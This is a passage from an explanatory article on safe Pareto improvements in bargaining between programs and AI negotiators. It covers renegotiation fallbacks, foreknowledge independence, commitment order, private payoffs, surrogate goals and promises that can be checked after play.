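Foreknowledge independence would prevent a guaranteed fallback from encouraging higher demands. DiGiovanni's main argument for this condition concerns players who never use SPIs. If Bobbesia doesn't use SPIs and demands 50, a foreknowledge-independent Aliceland also demands 50, and the nations divide the territory. An Aliceland that satisfies only participation independence demands 60, and they go to war. Preparing for an SPI, which was supposed to make conflict less harmful, would then have caused the war. DiGiovanni adds that the precise argument for requiring foreknowledge independence is unclear, although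 some researchers consider the condition important.

A player has little reason of its own to satisfy this condition. In the table above, demanding 50 instead of 60 lowers Aliceland's expected payoff by 4. Bobbesia could insist on the condition but would find it hard to check, because it can read in Aliceland's code that Aliceland demands 60 from everyone, but not whether Aliceland would have demanded 50 under other circumstances.

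Expecting an SPI may also affect decisions made long before it is used. DiGiovanni quotes Oesterheld's concern about someone who plans to have an AI manage their resources in 20 years and to protect it with an SPI. This plan might change many of the person's decisions in the meantime, including how to train the AI. Comparing the final program with its default would miss these changes.

One response is to have an agent that still has something to lose set the demands. DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's 2027 SPI agenda plans*, discusses this for surrogate goals, another kind of SPI. An agent gives its successor an additional goal, so that opponents threaten the new goal instead of the original one. If the successor adopts this goal before it sets its demands, it cares about the threats it will face and has a reason to stay moderate. If the original agent sets the demands first, it knows that opponents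 will threaten something it doesn't care about. DiGiovanni therefore suggests that other agents' incentives to agree to an SPI may depend on whether an agent adopts its surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitments.

### Judging opponents by crude signs

Conditional offers are supposed to discourage players from bargaining harder against those who use SPIs. If player 1 withholds the fallback from anyone who bargains harder for this reason, player 2 can't raise its demands in response to SPIs and still receive the fallback, so player 1 has no reason to expect higher demands. But this reasoning assumes that player 2 examines the exact terms of player 1's offer. According to DiGiovanni's agenda, James Faville and Finnveden object that player 2 might look only at a crude sign, such as whether player 1 uses SPIs at all.

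A crude rule can be attractive because it is hard to manipulate. If player 2's program examines the details of player 1's code, player 1 can choose those details to get concessions. The yielding program in the Scheduling Game has this weakness, since anyone can make it yield by submitting "always slot 1".

Player 2 may also infer something from whether a program renegotiates. Suppose player 2 doesn't renegotiate and believes that players who use SPIs are especially keen to avoid conflict, so that 40% of renegotiating programs would give in to a flat demand but only 20% of other programs would. Demanding slot 2 then has an expected payoff of 1.2 against a renegotiating program and 0.6 against any other. Giving in has a payoff of 1, so player 2 does best to demand slot 2 from programs that renegotiate and accept slot 1 from the rest.

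This rule hurts a player 1 whose default is "always slot 1". Player 1 would get 3 from player 2 without renegotiation, but gets 0 with it because the players miss each other. When renegotiation turns a clash into a meeting at slot 3, player 1 gains only 1. Player 1 should therefore renegotiate only if such clashes are more than three times as likely as meeting player 2's rule. For example, if the chance of meeting the rule is 5%, the chance of a clash that both programs would renegotiate must be more than 15%. The theorem assumes that player 1 is certain never to meet such a rule, so it doesn't need this calculation.

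However, Player 2 may be making a mistake by not renegotiating. If it renegotiated too, and the programs that refuse to give in were willing to accept slot 3 after a clash, its demand would be worth 1 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.8 rather than 1.2 against renegotiating programs. Player 2 therefore needs another reason to stay out: an earlier commitment might prevent it from renegotiating, or it might expect its refusal to change how others treat it.

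### Why a player might opt out

A 2026 post listed on the research page of the Center on Long-Term Risk, where DiGiovanni leads research on SPIs, discusses why an agent might expect to do better by opting out. Its main example is renegotiation. It describes three obstacles and when players can overcome each of them: the incentive to make higher demands, signaling aggressiveness, and the SPI selection problem.

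A player signals aggressiveness if its refusal of a fallback persuades others that it is prepared to fight. Suppose Aliceland demands the whole territory and thinks Bobbesia will give in with probability 0.4. With the PMM as a fallback, the demand has an expected payoff of 40. If Aliceland opts out and Bobbesia then gives in with probability *s*, the expected payoff is

100*s* − 50(1 − *s*).

This is more than 40 only if *s* is above 0.6, so Aliceland's refusal would have to make Bobbesia 1.5 times as likely to give in. If war left each nation with −200, *s* would have to be above 0.8. A more destructive war makes refusal a more dramatic signal, but Aliceland also loses more if Bobbesia doesn't give in.

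Refusing the fallback works as a signal only if the other side responds to it. If Bobbesia satisfies participation independence, it demands the same from Aliceland whether or not Aliceland takes part. Refusing the fallback then leaves the chance of success at 0.4, and Aliceland's expected payoff falls from 40 to 10. But if Bobbesia judges opponents by whether they use SPIs, it doesn't satisfy participation independence. If it then gives in more often to nations that refuse a fallback, Aliceland may gain by refusing one.

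## Does the guarantee hold when moves are sequential, payoffs are private or code cannot be checked?

The guarantee applies to players who commit at the same time, know each other's payoffs and can read each other's code. Real negotiators rarely meet all three conditions. DiGiovanni and colleagues call program games an idealized framework and leave most departures from it to later work.

### When one player commits first

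The proof compares how player 1's old and extended programs do against each program player 2 might submit. This works when the players commit simultaneously, because player 1's choice can't affect what player 2 writes. If player 2 reads player 1's program first, extending it may lead player 2 to write a different program, so the comparison no longer shows which program is better for player 1.

Suppose player 1 moves first in the Scheduling Game and submits "always slot 1". Player 2 reads this and can get a payoff of 1 by picking slot 1 or 0 by picking anything else. If player 2 picks slot 1, player 1 gets 3 and player 2 gets exactly its PMM payoff of 1. The same happens in other games, since the first mover's favorite efficient outcome always gives the second mover *m*₂.

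The exception is a game in which the second mover can secure more than *m*₂ by itself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, *m*₂ is 0, but a player who defects gets at least 1, so a first mover has to offer slightly more than 1. It can do this with a program that cooperates just over half the time against a program that always cooperates, and defects against any other program. The first mover then gets almost 2.5.

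Moving second therefore doesn't by itself push a player below its minimum. The danger is that the second mover refuses the first mover's demand. A player known for giving in encourages others to commit first, so it may resolve in advance to reject one-sided demands. Some decision theories recommend doing this, and DiGiovanni counts deciding to follow such a theory as itself a commitment. If player 2 resolved to reject such demands before reading "always slot 1", both players get 0.

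A fallback would protect them, but it can remove the first mover's advantage. Suppose player 1's program demands slot 1 and accepts slot 3 after a clash. Player 2 can get a payoff of 1 either by giving in or by refusing and renegotiating. Player 2 doesn't care which, but player 1 gets 3 in the first case and 1 in the second. Without the fallback, player 2 would have a clear reason to give in.

Player 1 could fix this by accepting a slightly worse fallback, such as meeting at slot 3 only nine times in ten. Player 2 would then get only 0.9 on average by refusing, so giving in would be better. This small penalty is enough because a second mover can see that the demand is firm. It has little effect when players commit simultaneously, because each hopes the other will yield. With this fallback, the players are guaranteed slightly less than the PMM.

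DiGiovanni reports that, in unpublished work, the core argument for the guarantee doesn't seem to depend on simultaneous commitment. But this needs a more precise check, because the order of moves intuitively changes the players' incentives. A player may announce its commitment early to influence what others choose.

Players who each fear moving second may also rush to commit. *Boomerang*, a protocol for such commitment races, imposes a waiting period during which no commitment is binding. At the end, each player confirms or withdraws its commitment, and can base this decision on what the others have already decided. Two players who had both demanded 60% of a resource could then discover the clash before either demand became binding, but they would still have to settle who backs down.

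### When players expect to think alike

Players may not see their choices as independent even when they choose simultaneously. For example, two copies of the same AI system might each expect the other to reason as it does. Each would then treat its own choice of program as evidence about the other's. The proof does not cover this case, because it assumes that player 1 has the same beliefs about player 2 whichever program player 1 considers.

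Such beliefs can strengthen the case for a fallback. If two players with hard default programs are sure that they will either both add the fallback or both leave it out, each expects 1 from adding it and 0 from leaving it out, so the proof's weak preference for adding it becomes strict.

They can also weaken it. Suppose player 1 demands slot 1 and thinks that players who add a fallback are less likely to give in. If it leaves out the fallback, it expects player 2 to give in with probability 0.6, for an average payoff of 1.8. If it adds the fallback, it expects player 2 to give in with probability 0.3 and otherwise accept slot 3, for an average of 1.6. Player 1 would then leave the fallback out.

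DiGiovanni also considers the more speculative possibility that advanced AI systems could make their commitments depend on the beliefs or decision theory behind each other's commitments. A program might then treat two opponents with identical code differently because they chose it for different reasons. The published theorem doesn't cover such programs.

### When payoffs are private

The programs need both players' payoffs to calculate the PMM and to check that a replacement outcome is better for both. A player who keeps its payoffs private can therefore influence the calculation by lying about them.

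In the version of the Scheduling Game with a fourth slot that pays (0,3), player 2 can make slot 4 appear to be its favorite by falsely claiming to value it at 3.1. Player 1's calculated minimum then falls from 1 to 0, so the programs may leave player 1 with nothing after a clash. The lie also gives player 1 a reason to demand less, because a clash is now worse for it.

In the original game, player 2 could instead claim that slot 1 is worth 2 to it rather than 1. Its minimum would then appear to be 2. After a clash, the programs might toss a coin between slots 2 and 3, which would give player 1 its minimum of 1 and player 2 an average of 2. Player 2 would really get only 1 by giving in, so because of the lie, the fallback rewards it for refusing.

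Players who can prove what their payoffs are might avoid these problems. In many settings, they end up revealing everything, because others assume the worst about anyone who stays silent. But proving one fact can expose another, as DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) illustrate in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* with two countries on the verge of war over a territory.

Country 1 offers to divide the territory but doesn't know whether country 2's army is weak or strong. If country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, a strong country 2 ends up going to war. Country 2 could invite inspectors to prove its strength, but they would also learn which of its two sites is weak. Suppose a surprise attack gives country 1 a payoff of 2 at the weak site and −3 at the other. Country 1 wouldn't attack without knowing which site is weak, because its average payoff would be −0.5.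 Inspections would let it attack the weak site and gain 2, so country 2 keeps the inspectors out and the war goes ahead.

DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is to make disclosure conditional. Each player submits a device, which can be a program, that decides both how to act and whether to reveal the player's private information. The devices work as follows:

- If all the devices match, they reveal their owners' information to each other and carry out an agreed plan.
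- If one player's device differs, the others share information among themselves but reveal nothing to that player, and they punish it.

Country 2 can therefore admit inspectors only if country 1 has committed not to exploit what they find. The punishing players keep their information secret because knowing it might let a player soften the punishment.

The resulting theorem resembles Tennenholtz's. An equilibrium can reach any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what it could expect under punishment, given its own private information. Earlier work by Françoise Forges, in which players couldn't prove their information, also required that nobody gain by lying about it. Verified disclosure removes that requirement, which makes more efficient outcomes possible. DiGiovanni and Clifton also build programs that achieve these results approximately, meaning that no player could gain more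 than a small amount by switching to a different program.

This doesn't yet guarantee the PMM. The theorem describes equilibria, in which the players are right about each other's strategies, and it assumes they start from the same probabilities for each other's private information. It also allows equilibria that give a player less than its minimum. In the version of the Scheduling Game without private information, for example, it allows any feasible outcome that gives each player at least 3/7.

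To extend the PMM guarantee to private payoffs, the programs would have to exchange verified payoffs before calculating the fallback. Each program could first check that the other would use the information only for that calculation, not to demand more. Researchers would also have to show that players with mistaken beliefs still want to take part. A player who can get a better fallback by hiding its payoffs might refuse, and payoffs may be harder to prove than the size of an army. DiGiovanni and colleagues think such a construction should be possible but leave it to future work.

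### When programs can't check each other's code

The renegotiation programs read code at almost every step, from checking that the other program can renegotiate to working out which outcome the defaults would have reached.

If programs can't read each other accurately, renegotiation may no longer be safe. Suppose player 2's program gives in and picks slot 1, but player 1's program mistakes it for a hard program that will renegotiate to slot 3. Player 1 then picks slot 3 while player 2 picks slot 1, and both get 0. Without renegotiation, they would have got 3 and 1.

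A conditional fallback requires checking what a player would have done under other circumstances, which is especially hard. If player 1's program has access only to player 2's actual demand, it can't determine whether that demand would have been lower without the fallback. DiGiovanni notes that a player may then fear that others will exploit its offer.

Partial information about the other program may still help. Duclaux and colleagues study programs that receive a belief about the other program instead of its exact code. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, greater transparency made more cooperation possible in equilibrium. But those players only need to establish that both will cooperate, and don't need to establish whether either has raised its demands.

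### Surrogate goals as a substitute

DiGiovanni suggests that surrogate goals, which an agent gives its successor to draw threats away from its original goal, might make such detailed checks unnecessary. Opponents would only need to verify that the successor has the new goal and full authority to negotiate.

Suppose an extortionist demands 20 from Aliceland and threatens to destroy a factory worth 50 to it. Carrying out the threat would cost the extortionist 5. Aliceland appoints an AI negotiator that cares as much about a worthless shed as about the factory, and destroying the shed would cost the extortionist only 4.9. If the negotiator gives in to either threat with probability 0.6, the average payoffs are:

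| Target of the threat | Extortionist | Aliceland |
|---|---|---|
| Factory | 10 | −32 |
| Shed | 10.04 | −12 |

The extortionist slightly prefers to threaten the shed, because it loses less when a threat fails. Aliceland gains much more, because it loses nothing of value when the extortionist carries out the threat. Aliceland still gives in just as often, so the extortionist has no reason to go back to threatening the factory.

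DiGiovanni calls this policy concession-equivalent. The negotiator has to be as likely to concede to a threat against the new goal as to an equally credible threat against the old one that would hurt the threatener slightly more to carry out. If the extortionist doubts that the negotiator cares about the shed, Aliceland can compensate the extortionist for the risk by conceding to threats against the shed that would hurt the extortionist less to carry out.

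However, surrogate goals don't guarantee the PMM. This game has two efficient outcomes. Either Aliceland pays, which gives the extortionist 20 and Aliceland −20, or nobody pays or destroys anything, which gives both 0. The extortionist's minimum across these outcomes is therefore 0, but a failed threat against the shed leaves it with −4.9. Aliceland gets 0 in that case, which is above its minimum of −20.

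Verifying a negotiator's goal may also be difficult. Sauerberg and Oesterheld argue that it takes a great deal of insight into how the negotiator makes decisions, which seems unattainable when the negotiator is a person or a group. They therefore study promises that others can check by watching what the players do.

### Promises that can be checked after play

Courts can enforce such promises through contracts, and players who break their promises may lose their reputation. Sauerberg and Oesterheld consider three types of promise. The first is disarmament, in which a player promises not to take certain actions.

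In their example, Alice and Bob negotiate a contract, and each makes a low, medium or high demand. Alice, a lawyer, can add loopholes, and Bob can insist on a simple contract to limit the harm. Adding loopholes is better for Alice whatever Bob does, so Bob insists on a simple contract. If Alice publicly promises to leave out loopholes, Bob can accept a more flexible contract. This raises each player's payoff by 1 for every combination of demands, so neither has a reason to change their demand. For example, if both demand too much, each gets 2 instead of 1.

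The second type of promise uses a token game. Moves in this game have no effect until the players translate the result into real actions, as the two countries did with lotteries in the seaway dispute.

Token games can't help in the Scheduling Game. For the players to treat the token game like the original, each player's payoff *v* must become *mv* + *b*, where *m* is positive. At the efficient outcomes (3,1) and (1,3), neither player can gain without the other losing, so a safe change must keep player 1's payoffs of 3 and 1 the same. The only formula of this form that keeps both the same leaves every payoff unchanged, including the 0 from a failed meeting. The alternative is to replace the whole game with one outcome that is at least as good as every other for both players. That outcome would have to pay (3,3), which is impossible.

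Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that the formula fails in this way for any two-player game with at least two different efficient payoff pairs among the outcomes left after removing dominated actions. Chicken is another example. Token games work in the seaway dispute because sending the navy against a mere announcement pays 5 and 0, which isn't efficient there. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight*, Sauerberg has also worked on ways to make such improvements possible in more games.

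The third type is default remapping, in which players reveal their default actions and promise to replace them. They can do this jointly, much as renegotiation programs do, but sometimes one player can do it alone. In one of Sauerberg and Oesterheld's games, player 1 promises to replace each of two tempting actions with a restrained counterpart. Player 2 then has no reason to protect itself, and both players do better.

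The table compares the results of a clash with the PMM in each game:

| Promise and game | Clash before | Clash after | PMM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disarmament: contract | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Token game: seaway | −10, −10 | −4, −4 | −10, −10 |
| One-player remapping: temptation | 1, 1 | 2, 2 or 3, 2 | 3, 0 |
| Joint remapping: Scheduling Game | 0, 0 | 1, 1 if they choose slot 3 | 1, 1 |

Disarmament leaves Alice below her minimum after a clash, and remapping by one player can do the same to player 1. The seaway result is above the PMM, but that minimum is only −10, which offers little protection because even the original war meets it. The minimum is this low because a country gets −10 if it alone claims the other's territory, an outcome that is efficient but that neither country would choose. A country that conceded to the other's navy would get 0 in the original game and 2 in the token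 game, compared with −4 from a clash.

Whenever the players can reach the PMM, they can secure it through joint remapping by agreeing to raise any payoff below a player's minimum to that minimum and leave the others unchanged. But Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove only that some safe improvement exists whenever the defaults might lead to an inefficient outcome. They don't show that the players would choose this remapping, and player 1 might insist on replacing a failed meeting with slot 1 instead. The projections in DiGiovanni and colleagues' programs address that disagreement, but those programs rely on readable code.

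The players must also be able to prove what their defaults were. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest that this is possible for someone who plans to copy a public figure's strategy or follow advice from a forthcoming paper. Without proof, a player in the Scheduling Game whose default was to give in could falsely claim that it was to demand its favorite slot. If the players had agreed to replace a clash with slot 3, the lie would carry no risk. The liar would get 3 if the other player's default was to give in, and 1 if the other player's default was to demand its own favorite slot.
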